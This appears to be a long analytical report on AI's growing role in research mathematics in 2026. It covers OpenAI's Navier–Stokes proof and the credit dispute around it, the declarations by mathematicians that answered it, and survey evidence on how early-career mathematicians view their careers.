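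*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new model, which they had been training for four days, to work on every open Millennium problem and a few easier questions. For Navier–Stokes, they gave some groups of agents statements A and B and other groups C and D. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found blowup in the unforced Euler equations. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents found blowup with a smooth force, which proves C and D. Formalising the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

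OpenAI published a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean. Gamburd wrote soon afterwards that, as far as was publicly known, no human had read all of the paper. Company representatives told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* That is several thousand times what OpenAI's ten August results would cost at customer prices. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards it, said only that it was contemplating the news that the problem had "apparently been settled".

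### What Buckmaster alleges and what OpenAI denies

Both sides agree that OpenAI tried the problem because of internet rumours that Anthropic's models had solved one of the Millennium problems. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this explanation. OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and it recognises that they were first to prove blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth force. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI benefited from anything more than the rumour.

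Buckmaster became suspicious when OpenAI told him that its proof used a force. He knew of almost nobody else attacking the problem that way, and he didn't think a model given only the problem statement would choose that direction within days. OpenAI's account offers a fairly ordinary explanation. The official problem includes versions with a force, and OpenAI assigned them to separate groups of agents. The similarity of the proofs is harder to interpret. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used a quite different method from the pair's but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. That similarity would be strong evidence of copying if the method had existed only in the pair's drafts, but Quanta Magazine found that both teams had relied heavily on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa,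 which the European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's paper cites. The Navier–Stokes proofs would therefore be similar whether or not the pair's drafts had also influenced OpenAI's.

Those drafts had been in Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on them and says he got no answer. On 8 September OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, but added that it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models. A day later, the company told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports both statements.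 The second is much stronger, but it covers only those two months, which include the August breakthrough but not the drafts from the earlier, slower part of the year. Those earlier drafts were probably much less useful to a competitor.

Nobody outside OpenAI can currently test either statement. According to TNW, it would help to know which Codex plan the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on data from that plan, and what the agents' logs contain. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. He has also written that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and is "not accusing anyone of anything".

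OpenAI's own account partly supports Buckmaster on the amount of human help. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, first wrote to Alpöge that a model had found the proof "with very little human input". But people at OpenAI had divided up the versions of the problem, moved agents between problems and passed ideas between groups. Bubeck replies that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. If so, "very little human input" is a fair description of the mathematics, but it leaves out the work people did to manage the search.

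The accounts of two calls on 6 September differ more sharply. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship and, when Buckmaster said he would go public, asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck admits asking this, says he retracted it at once, and has apologised for "this extremely poor choice of words". He denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he said this would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. Buckmaster's statement also mentions an offer for him alone to write up the Navier–Stokes result. The two men may therefore be describing the same offer, although Buckmaster heard a threat and Bubeck says he was trying to be generous. No independent account of the calls has emerged, as TNW noted at the time.

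Bubeck adds that he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic because the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models. Even if the collaboration was personal, Anthropic stood to gain from an employee's success, and each company had a reason to want its own version believed.

Some of the damage doesn't depend on who is right. On 3 September, while OpenAI's agents were still running, Tao used Navier–Stokes in a thread as an example of how an AI solution could hurt a field. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), he imagined a company running the whole search in private with enormous computing power, solving the problem while mathematics gained almost nothing. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were learning little from the solution.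 Tao also warned, in a post that Live Science quotes, that even a rumour about someone's work on a big problem can now set off an AI effort that flattens it. Mathematicians who expect this have good reason to keep their best ideas secret.

### The November proof

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations without a force. They and Matei Coiculescu also published a proof for the Euler equations without a force. Both proofs involved heavy use of AI and have versions that a computer can check. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) calls the Euler proof "human-readable" and ranks it as the best digested of that week's results, ahead of the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs.

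The November theorem is stronger than OpenAI's and answers the question most people would have had in mind, whether a fluid can blow up without outside interference. It doesn't settle the September dispute. In September the pair believed they also had blowup for a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with weakened friction, but Lean had not finished checking the proof. By November, OpenAI's proofs had been public for ten weeks. The new proof therefore shows that the pair could finish the programme, but not how far they would have got if OpenAI had not worked on the problem.

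### A similar dispute in biology

Anthropic soon faced a similar complaint. In September it said that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic replied that Claude does not train on users' transcripts and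 that the company's biology team has no access to them.

In both cases, researchers had put unpublished work into a company's product, the company then announced a closely related result, and its defence rested on its own description of how it handles data. The biological case is less clear, though. Mathematicians can state exactly what each side proved, and the difference between a fluid with a force and one without is clear enough for OpenAI to concede priority on one theorem and claim it on another. As of early October, nobody knew what the new enzymes do, so whether two findings are the same is a matter of judgement. In biology, it would therefore be easier for a company to dismiss a justified complaint and for a researcher to make an unjustified one.

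### Why AI companies want theorems

OpenAI wrote that its goal in releasing the Navier–Stokes result was to report on "the substantial progress of our AI models", and that the public should know what to expect from upcoming ones. A theorem suits this purpose well. Because a proof can be checked automatically, reporters don't need to trust the company about whether the answer is right. Gamburd points out that automatic checking also spares developers the cost of human graders in training. And newspaper readers can appreciate that a problem has been open for ninety years and has a million-dollar prize without following the argument.

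Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, writes that the industry regards conquering mathematics as the way to persuade investors that a company is on the path to superintelligence. He quotes the slogan "Solve math, solve everything" from Math Inc., a start-up that builds AI for mathematics. Harrison Dahme, whose firm invested in the company, opens *Why We Invested in Math Inc* with the same slogan and calls physics, biology, chemistry and software flavours of applied mathematics. He argues that as machines write most of the world's code, assurance that the code is correct will be scarce. The founders of another start-up, Harmonic, work on the thesis that understanding mathematics helps a system reason about much of the rest of the world, according to *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About*, an interview with them by the investment firm Sequoia.

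The best-known critic of this reasoning is Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University. In his June 2026 Boston Review essay *Knowledge Collapse*, he writes that AI researchers have targeted mathematics "as both a challenge and a trophy" since the 1950s, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon predicted that computers would match people at mathematics, music, chess and psychotherapy within a decade. He criticizes an argument, common among mathematicians, that AI will solve mathematics because it solved Go and both are games. The argument is invalid because it doesn't establish that what holds for one game holds for every other. He thinks the industry values mathematics as the purest form of reasoning but has no commercial use for understanding, which mathematicians say is their goal.

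Harris told AFP that the main AI companies are in "a competition to the death" and are using mathematics to attract investment (*Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, The Star). At the time, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, were moving towards stock market listings.

The results since June have disappointed anyone who hoped that AI would not solve mathematics, but they don't undermine Harris's account of the companies' motives, because an advertisement can be accurate. The gap he found in the argument about Go also appears in Math Inc.'s slogan. This kind of training should work best in a field with a free and perfect checker, so success there may be weak evidence of success in fields without one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, however, told The Washington Post, in *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, that companies chose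 mathematics as a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence. His inference from mathematics to other work is stronger for general-purpose models than it would have been for a Go program, since the companies sell the same kind of model to lawyers and programmers.

As with most advertising, the companies choose what to show. OpenAI's August announcement left out the failed attempts, as Willison (2026) noticed the same day. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had written about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, across all the problems they attempted, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. More than half went on other problems, and OpenAI announced a solution to only one of those, the Euler question.

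### OpenAI's August statement and the complaints about credit

OpenAI set out what it owes mathematicians in its August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It wrote that a technology company alone cannot answer the questions raised by AI mathematics, and it expressed respect for the signers of the Leiden Declaration, a June statement by mathematicians concerned about AI. It took responsibility for the proofs' correctness and argued that people should not put their names as authors on a proof that came wholly from an AI model, because this would give a false picture of what the model did and of what human intellectual work is. It also pointed to a program that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models.

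Within days mathematicians were complaining about credit for the ideas the model had used, an issue the statement hardly touched. One of the ten results improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can pack together in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, but OpenAI presented the argument as its own. Miller called this systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct. Another result, on non-sofic groups, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but later changed the wording.

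Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper, and blames "the big PR machine" for the claim about a decade without progress. He seems right to separate the paper from the publicity. Human authors also miss citations, and OpenAI told Scientific American that it would update the paper, "consistent with standard academic practice". But a press release reaches far more people than the paper does, and hardly any of them will see the correction. The error also made the model look more original than it was. Language models make the attribution problem worse, because they are trained on a huge literature and can reproduce an idea without any record of where it came from.

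Buckmaster, by contrast, wrote in September that the ideas behind his and Alpöge's proof belonged to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

### Mathematicians and the companies

The companies also need mathematicians, as employees and as judges of the models' output. In early August about 40 mathematicians met for a day at OpenAI's San Francisco offices to discuss what to do once AI becomes "robustly superhuman" at research mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics", about a worst case in which AI produces so much research that there is little reason to keep human experts. He considers that outcome unlikely. Bubeck, who helped organise the meeting, described other possibilities to The Washington Post, which has a content partnership with OpenAI. He said mathematics might come to resemble software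 engineering, with hundreds of people working on one problem, or museum curation, with people selecting from what AI discovers.

Not all the guests were friendly to the industry. One guest, Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, was an organiser of the Leiden Declaration. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who had helped prepare a human-written version of the unit distance proof, told the Post that the best models explain the easy parts of an argument at length and rush through the hard parts.

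Jacob Tsimerman, who helped to organise the OpenAI meeting, had announced on 23 July, just after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI, for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that he wanted to use the publicity to direct people into AI safety. He also said he felt "quite confident" that AI would very shortly surpass what professional mathematicians currently do. Yu Deng, another new Fields medallist, disagreed at the same press conference and predicted that AI would help mathematicians without replacing them. Nothing suggests that Tsimerman exaggerated for OpenAI's benefit, and his job there is in safety, not marketing. Still, few endorsements could help an AI company more than that of a new Fields medallist who says its technology will soon surpass his profession and then joins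 it.

Start-ups are recruiting too. Axiom, which wants to bring about a "mathematical renaissance", says in *We humans yearn for discoveries* that it is assembling a team with mastery of AI, programming languages and mathematics. Harmonic has raised more than $250 million. Harris calculates in Boston Review that the combined market value of such ventures and the established AI companies would pay for 200 mathematics PhDs a year for the next 500 years. The United States lost 200 this year through cuts to graduate programmes, which gives young mathematicians a reason to apply to the companies instead.

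Some mathematicians' ties to AI companies don't involve a job. In the week before the Leiden Declaration came out, OpenAI posted a video in which Tao praised the potential of its products to support research. Harris told AFP that Tao is "a very generous person" but that it isn't healthy to keep turning to one person as though he were the voice of mathematics. Three months later, many reporters turned to Tao for a mathematician's criticism of how OpenAI had handled Navier–Stokes.

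## Two declarations by mathematicians and the replies to them

Mathematicians published two widely signed declarations about AI in 2026. A group that had met at a workshop released the first in June, after spending about eight months writing it. Twenty-five Fields medallists released the second in September, after discussing it for about a week and days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result.

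### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025, mathematicians, historians, philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden to discuss mathematics and AI, and some of them decided to write a joint statement. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* came out on 2 June 2026. Michael Harris, one of its 16 authors, wrote in his newsletter *Silicon Reckoner* (2026) that the work took longer than planned. He said that the group's members had "extremely varied" relations to AI and that they discussed several possible scopes for the statement at length.

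The International Mathematical Union, the world federation of national mathematical societies, endorsed it. The endorsement gave it standing, but the union can't make a university or a company follow it. More than 150 mathematicians had signed when the first reports appeared, according to headlines collected by Leiden University (2026). It had 2,616 signatures by 19 June and more than 3,000 by 26 July.

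The Leiden Declaration lists five values of mathematical research and five threats to them. Tim Gowers took part in the workshop but didn't sign. In July he answered each threat in a blog post, *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, and set out his own position.

| Value | Threat from AI | Gowers's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and explain why a result is true | Models write plausible but faulty arguments, which strain refereeing | Less of a problem than in 2025, because models make fewer mistakes and formalising is easier |
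| Named authors take credit and responsibility | Models use published work without citing it, and some developers obtained that work by exploiting licences or violating copyright | A problem now, but it will fade as ownership of theorems breaks down |
| Anyone can check an argument without proprietary tools | Hiring and funding may favour AI use, which disadvantages people who lack access or refuse to use companies' tools | A genuine problem, above all unequal access |
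| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards | Companies publicise results before experts can evaluate them | Less serious, because critics quickly point out hype |
| Experts choose the questions and keep understanding alive | Companies may favour problems that suit automation, and understanding may be lost | Possible, but mathematicians have a lot of power here |

The match between values and threats is loose in the third row, where the value concerns checking proofs and the threat concerns careers.

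The authors make recommendations to individual mathematicians, to mathematical organisations and non-profit funders, and to governments and industry. One of the eleven for individuals is to "affirm the humanity of authorship", meaning that credit and responsibility should never pass to automated systems. They ask organisations to insist that results still appear in peer-reviewed journals, books or proceedings, and to draw up sample licences so that nobody trains a model on an author's work without consent. Their advice to governments not to believe the hype about AI made headlines. Companies could meet several of the complaints by citing the human work behind a result and publishing a full paper with each announcement.

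The underlying argument has three premises: mathematical research has five characteristics worth preserving, AI as people now develop and use it threatens all five, and mathematicians can choose whether and how to adopt it. The conclusion is that mathematicians should use that choice to protect the discipline.

The premise about choice has held up least well. By October, OpenAI could run a model on about 4,000 open problems without the cooperation of the people who worked on them, so an individual mathematician can no longer keep AI away from a problem by refusing to use it. Collective choices about journals, hiring and prizes still matter.

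### Which values are worth keeping

Gowers questions the first premise. He agrees that mathematicians widely hold these values, but asks which of them they should still fight for. He imagines an AI that reads the literature, solves problems by itself, formalises every solution and explains each one as fully as anybody wants. In that world, nobody would have anything to take credit or responsibility for. Gowers would miss the satisfaction of a long struggle with a problem, but he finds it hard to argue that the world should do mathematics the slow way because a tiny fraction of people enjoy it. He suggests that it might be no worse for theorems to have no owners than for stars not to be named after astronomers.

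This is a good objection to the recommendation on authorship. In the unit distance case, people wrote a clear explanation of the disproof, and the model relied on difficult mathematics by other people, but no human found the solution, so it would be false to credit one with it.

His objection to the recommendation on training data is weaker. He writes that almost all papers now appear on arXiv before they appear in a journal, and that mathematicians are delighted when others learn from their work, so it is unclear what right a machine violates by learning from it too. But mathematicians expect someone who learns from a paper to cite it, and the complaints about OpenAI's August papers were about citation. His argument also doesn't cover unpublished drafts, such as the ones Buckmaster had in Codex.

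Gowers is also unwilling to defend the journals, and would welcome it if a flood of AI-written papers made the present system unsustainable. He is much more worried about losing expert mathematicians. If a pandemic killed all mathematicians and nobody else, he writes, the literature would survive but reviving the subject would take decades. AI could have a similar effect if people no longer had a reason to spend years becoming experts, because papers would multiply with no community that understood them. He thinks mathematicians should try very hard to prevent this, a position close to that of the authors on the fifth value.

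### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, from Pierre Deligne (1978) to Yu Deng (2026), published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) posted. Tao regretted that there had been no time to consult as there had been before the Leiden Declaration. By 16 September the new declaration's website listed more than 7,200 signatories, according to *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The Leiden Declaration had taken weeks to reach 3,000, but it did not come out during a public dispute.

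The medallists write that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new methods. Other mathematicians then studied and simplified these methods in talks and discussions, until ideally a textbook made them accessible to students. Some ideas became tools for everyone decades or centuries later. Students also develop slowly, and advisers often suggest problems mainly to teach them skills. The medallists complain that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or citations. They write that ideas conceived by AI "would never become fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

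Their central claim is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A proxy is something people measure because they can't easily measure what they want. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for learning, but a leaked answer sheet raises marks without any learning. The idea predates their answer to OpenAI. Thurston put understanding first in 1994, and in August Collas called theorems and proofs the residue of the work and human understanding its product.

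Written out in steps, the medallists' argument is roughly this:

1. The primary goal of mathematics is human understanding.
2. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new understanding, because people could not find one without new ideas.
3. AI companies pursue solutions as a benchmark, so solutions now arrive without the understanding.
4. Once a problem is solved in this way, it no longer leads people to new ideas or trains students.
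5. Therefore the companies' race to solve problems damages mathematics, even when the solutions are correct.

Events since September support the third step only in part. Mathematicians learned little from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in its first two weeks, but in November Tao described a proof of blowup in the Euler equations, made with heavy use of AI, as human-readable. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari calls the October papers "atrociously written" but sees "some tremendous ideas" in them. So people can gain understanding from an AI solution if they work to extract it. The medallists allow for this, but their warning that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground" depends more on the fourth step.

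### Gowers, Nguyen and Gans

Gowers declined to sign this declaration too, and explained why in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026). He starts with a point in its favour. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125. Their differences are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences of those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are always 6. The attempt failed, but when he later studied such sequences, he understood them much better because he had discovered them himself.

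He objects to the first step of the argument. In an essay 25 years ago, he described a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who value understanding as a means of solving problems to those who value problems as a means to understanding. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having people all along this spectrum. He worries that the declaration could be read as a judgment that many mathematicians, himself included, have the wrong temperament. He agrees that there is a crisis and does not want the profession to divide into camps.

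In case readers suspect his motives, Gowers writes that he has contacts at OpenAI and has had early, free access to its models, but that the company has never paid him. He adds that AI progress has removed one of the main reasons for his Cambridge research group, which studies how people prove theorems to try to make computers do it.

His objection refutes the claim that all mathematicians have the same primary goal. The rest of the argument can still hold with the weaker premise that understanding is one of the goals of mathematics. The loss to problem-solvers may be more direct. In July, Gowers wrote that GPT-5.6 Pro had solved two problems he had thought hard about, each in one attempt. He said it felt like having a rug pulled out from under him, though he was also quite pleased to see the problems solved.

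Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, predicts in Proofs and Prompts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics is in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians have moved from geometric constructions to symbols, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. They routinely rely on theorems they haven't digested, and the classification of finite simple groups is too long for any one of them to absorb fully. In his view, using formally verified AI proofs would extend that practice, and deciding which ones deserve a group's effort might help mathematicians see what is worth understanding. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since nature is full of things that people don't fully understand. He adds that finding longitude once attracted enormous effort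 and large rewards, and that nobody misses the problem now that GPS has solved it. He also writes that if famous problems turn out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power, that is itself a discovery.

Nguyen's history is sound, although the mathematicians who proved the classification could each explain their own part. The longitude comparison assumes the point in dispute. A captain needed only his ship's position, so a device that supplied it was enough, but the medallists claim that a theorem alone does not give mathematicians what they want.

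The economist Joshua Gans replied the day after the declaration in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans 2026). He compares the medallists to people who miss the library shelves where they used to come across a better book than the one they wanted. He sums up their argument as "the journey is the point". He finds it puzzling for several reasons and thinks mathematicians should be celebrating. They had worked on the Millennium problems for decades, so they should already have had the benefits of the journey. When Grigori Perelman, a famous recluse, solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, the profession gave him a Fields Medal and no one published a lament. People can still work on a solved problem as if it were open. Mathematicians also set the benchmark themselves, attached a million dollars to it and never ruled out computers.

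Some of Gans's argument doesn't fit the facts. The benefits had not all arrived, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed their method for fluids only in the past several years. Gans also writes that nobody complained before a solution was found, but three months earlier the Leiden declaration had objected to the companies' use of mathematics for publicity. The Perelman comparison supports the medallists more than it seems to. Perelman's papers were terse, and several teams spent years working out the details, which is the process the medallists describe. The same could happen with AI proofs, though the teams working on Perelman's papers could ask him questions and knew that finding the details would earn them credit. Gans concedes that people seldom work as hard without the reward. This supports the medallists' fourth step, because a problem can remain instructive and still lose the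 people who would have worked on it.

His point about the benchmark is harder to answer, and some mathematicians agree with it. Writing as head of the French Mathematical Society, Gallagher (2026) says in *Slow Maths* that the profession gave ever larger prizes to a few people and watched "amused or even flattered" as a foundation offered dollars for a short list of problems.

### What the medallists left out

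The medallists write that mathematics must adapt "in several ways" but do not name any. They don't ask companies to delay announcements, disclose failed attempts or pay for the work of understanding a proof. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich whose reply appears beside Nguyen's in Proofs and Prompts, was "completely dissatisfied" for this reason. His response to the claim that companies and mathematicians have different goals is "Well, of course". He agrees that understanding matters more than output, but points out that universities count papers and journals compete for results. He writes that it would be strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thinks 25 Fields medallists could have pushed institutions to change what they reward.

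Calegari also thinks mathematicians should concentrate on hiring, publishing and training, over which they have far more control than over "trillion-dollar companies". Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, accepts the proxy argument and asks which proxy should come next. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he suggests giving academic credit for explanations. A declaration that needed the support of 25 people within a week perhaps could not include such proposals, since its signatories may well disagree about them.

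### The Royal Society letter

Five days after the medallists' declaration, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, about the risk that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, writes that people often dismiss such warnings as company hype. He argues that mathematicians can see "independently, and very clearly" how fast AI is developing, and should say loudly that this is very worrying. Tao supported the letter but couldn't sign it because he had worked with the AI industry.

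Mathematicians can judge well how fast AI is progressing, because they know how difficult the problems it has solved are. The danger to humanity also depends on whether people can keep control of more capable systems, and mathematicians are not experts on that. The letter's authority therefore comes from its signatories' independence, while the medallists' authority comes from their knowledge of mathematics. The medallists mention all of humanity, but the danger they describe is that people will forget what their work was for.

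### Who decides what counts as mathematics

In Abbott's terms, the June and September declarations are claims to jurisdiction, but the letter to the Royal Society is not. The Leiden declaration claims for mathematicians the right to evaluate results and choose research questions. The medallists make the bolder claim that, if the goal is understanding, a correct proof from an AI model is unfinished and mathematicians are the people who can finish it. They are redefining the problem as their own, as Abbott says professions do. Calegari does something similar when he writes that solving every problem in the Langlands program, a web of conjectures connected with number theory, would no more "solve number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry.

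The claim is vulnerable if AI also becomes good at explaining. Doğan asks why anyone should assume it won't, and Gowers wondered in July whether some future ChatGPT could write the ideal textbook for each reader. Human understanding would still require human learners, but perhaps far fewer professional researchers.

### What has changed

OpenAI has accepted part of the claim. It approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including Gowers and Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' declaration. The members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. OpenAI announced the group on 21 September in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and attributed its creation to discussions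 inside the company about how quickly its model was solving problems. The declaration, published ten days earlier, may have contributed, but nothing shows that it was the cause.

OpenAI has taken the advisory group's advice on how to publish results, but not on which problems to attempt. With the October release, it set up procedures for revising papers and correcting citations. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it credits the group's advice and promises better-written papers next time. But according to the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026), the group had begun its advice by saying that companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models at all. The association accused OpenAI of ignoring this and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Later that month, the advisory group asked OpenAI to release a result it was holding back, writing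 that the formal proof was complete and there was "no scientific reason" for further delay (quoted by theHigherGeometer, 27 October 2026).

Journals have been slower. In late October, mathematicians were still debating how authors should disclose AI use and who should pay for checking. *Let's stop writing papers…* (Morris, 2026), part of a series of essays on these questions, favours moving away from journal papers, nearly the opposite of what the Leiden declaration recommended. The essay opens with a note on how Morris used ChatGPT.

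No major funder is publicly known to have changed its grant rules because of either declaration. Companies were already funding the institutions that might have resisted. Google DeepMind and Google.org support a programme to pioneer the use of AI in mathematical research, and Rives's *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative* lists the Institute for Advanced Study, which hosts the advisory group, among its five partners.

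## Early-career mathematicians and proposals for training, hiring and credit

PhD students and postdocs have more reason than Fields medallists to worry about jobs, because they have to apply for them while the profession argues about what a theorem is worth. On 10 September, two days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley, came to hear Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for the start-up Axiom. He warned them that they might be graduating into a profession "that might not even exist", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). The audience was angry and kept interrupting his slides with questions. In July, at the international congress in Philadelphia, a reporter for Understanding AI had spoken to more than 20 mathematicians, including incoming graduate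 students, and found many of them optimistic.

### The MIT survey

The best evidence on what early-career mathematicians think comes from a survey by three graduate students in MIT's mathematics department, including Dora Woodruff. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), they had planned a small questionnaire to gather opinions for a letter to their department. The questionnaire spread, and 268 people from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, replied anonymously. Most were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. The students published the results on 29 October.

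Respondents were asked whether the "probability of you continuing in academic math after your PhD/postdoc" had increased or decreased "over the last couple of months". Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives that wording and says the period began in mid-July. The table combines figures from Romero, DeepTech and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*. The percentages have different bases because not everyone answered every question.

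| Subject | Who is counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of continuing in academic mathematics | respondents | 69.9% lower, about 9% higher |
| Getting a job that can lead to tenure | those who answered on job prospects | 76.3% expect AI to make it harder, 6.9% easier |
| Motivation for research | respondents | 77% less motivated, 10% more |
| Using AI in research | those who rated the experience | 54.8% dislike it, 31% like it |
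| Paying for an AI subscription themselves | those who use AI in research | more than 60% |
| Paying $200 a month for the top ChatGPT plan | all 268 | about 17% |

The 69.9 per cent is about 187 people, but the question measured only the direction of the change. A student who went from 90 to 80 per cent sure of staying counts the same as one who has given up. In answer to another question, which comes closer to measuring actual departures, 81 per cent said they had considered changing their career or academic plans because of AI, but only 8 per cent, or roughly 20 people, had decided to do so.

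Many of those who pay for AI don't enjoy using it. According to DeepTech, they pay because they are afraid of falling behind in the race to publish. A $200 monthly subscription costs $2,400 a year, a lot on a graduate stipend. Of those who described how they use AI, 85 per cent use it to search the literature, 68 per cent to look for errors, and 54 per cent to prove particular results. Only 13 per cent had used it to generate complete proofs.

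The three students caution that their respondents were volunteers and do not represent all mathematicians. People who are worried about AI are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. If they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, a result of 70 per cent would correspond to about 54 per cent in the whole population, which is still a majority. Respondents also answered at the end of a period when AI companies had announced one famous result after another. Their feelings could recover, as Romero concedes, or get worse, since they replied before Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

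### Secrecy and credit

Some written answers describe changes that have already happened. In one, a research group told a visitor about a problem it had been working on for months, and everyone agreed to solve it without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the head of the group an AI-generated proof. Other respondents have stopped discussing unfinished work online or listing directions for future research at the end of their papers. Some complained that their advisers tell them to ask AI, or that professors send them AI-generated proofs to check.

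Early-career people have the most to lose from this because they have the fewest finished results. The project to formalise Viazovska's sphere-packing theorem is an example from before the survey. According to Avigad, Math Inc. joined the volunteers' project in November 2025, then went silent and finished the formal proof in secret. Hariharan, a first-year PhD student who had based his master's thesis on the project, learned of this only shortly before the announcement and came to Avigad's office looking pale. Prominent members of the Lean community supported the team, and the company agreed to share credit and help tidy up the code. That was a good outcome, but it depended on senior people with enough influence to make a company listen, and a student whose problem is solved by a stranger with an AI subscription can't expect the same help.

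### Money and ordinary attrition

Funding cuts can also change young scientists' plans sharply, even if AI has not started doing their work. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) describes a survey of 916 biomedical PhD students and postdocs, conducted shortly after the major changes to US science funding that began in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to remain in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points, and satisfaction with having done a PhD fell by 16.

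The headline numbers from the two surveys are not comparable. Azoulay and colleagues measured the drop in the number of people who called themselves likely to stay, while the MIT students counted everyone whose chances of staying had dropped at all. If every member of a group went from 80 to 70 per cent sure of staying, the MIT survey would show that 100 per cent of them had become less likely to stay, while the biomedical survey might show no decline.

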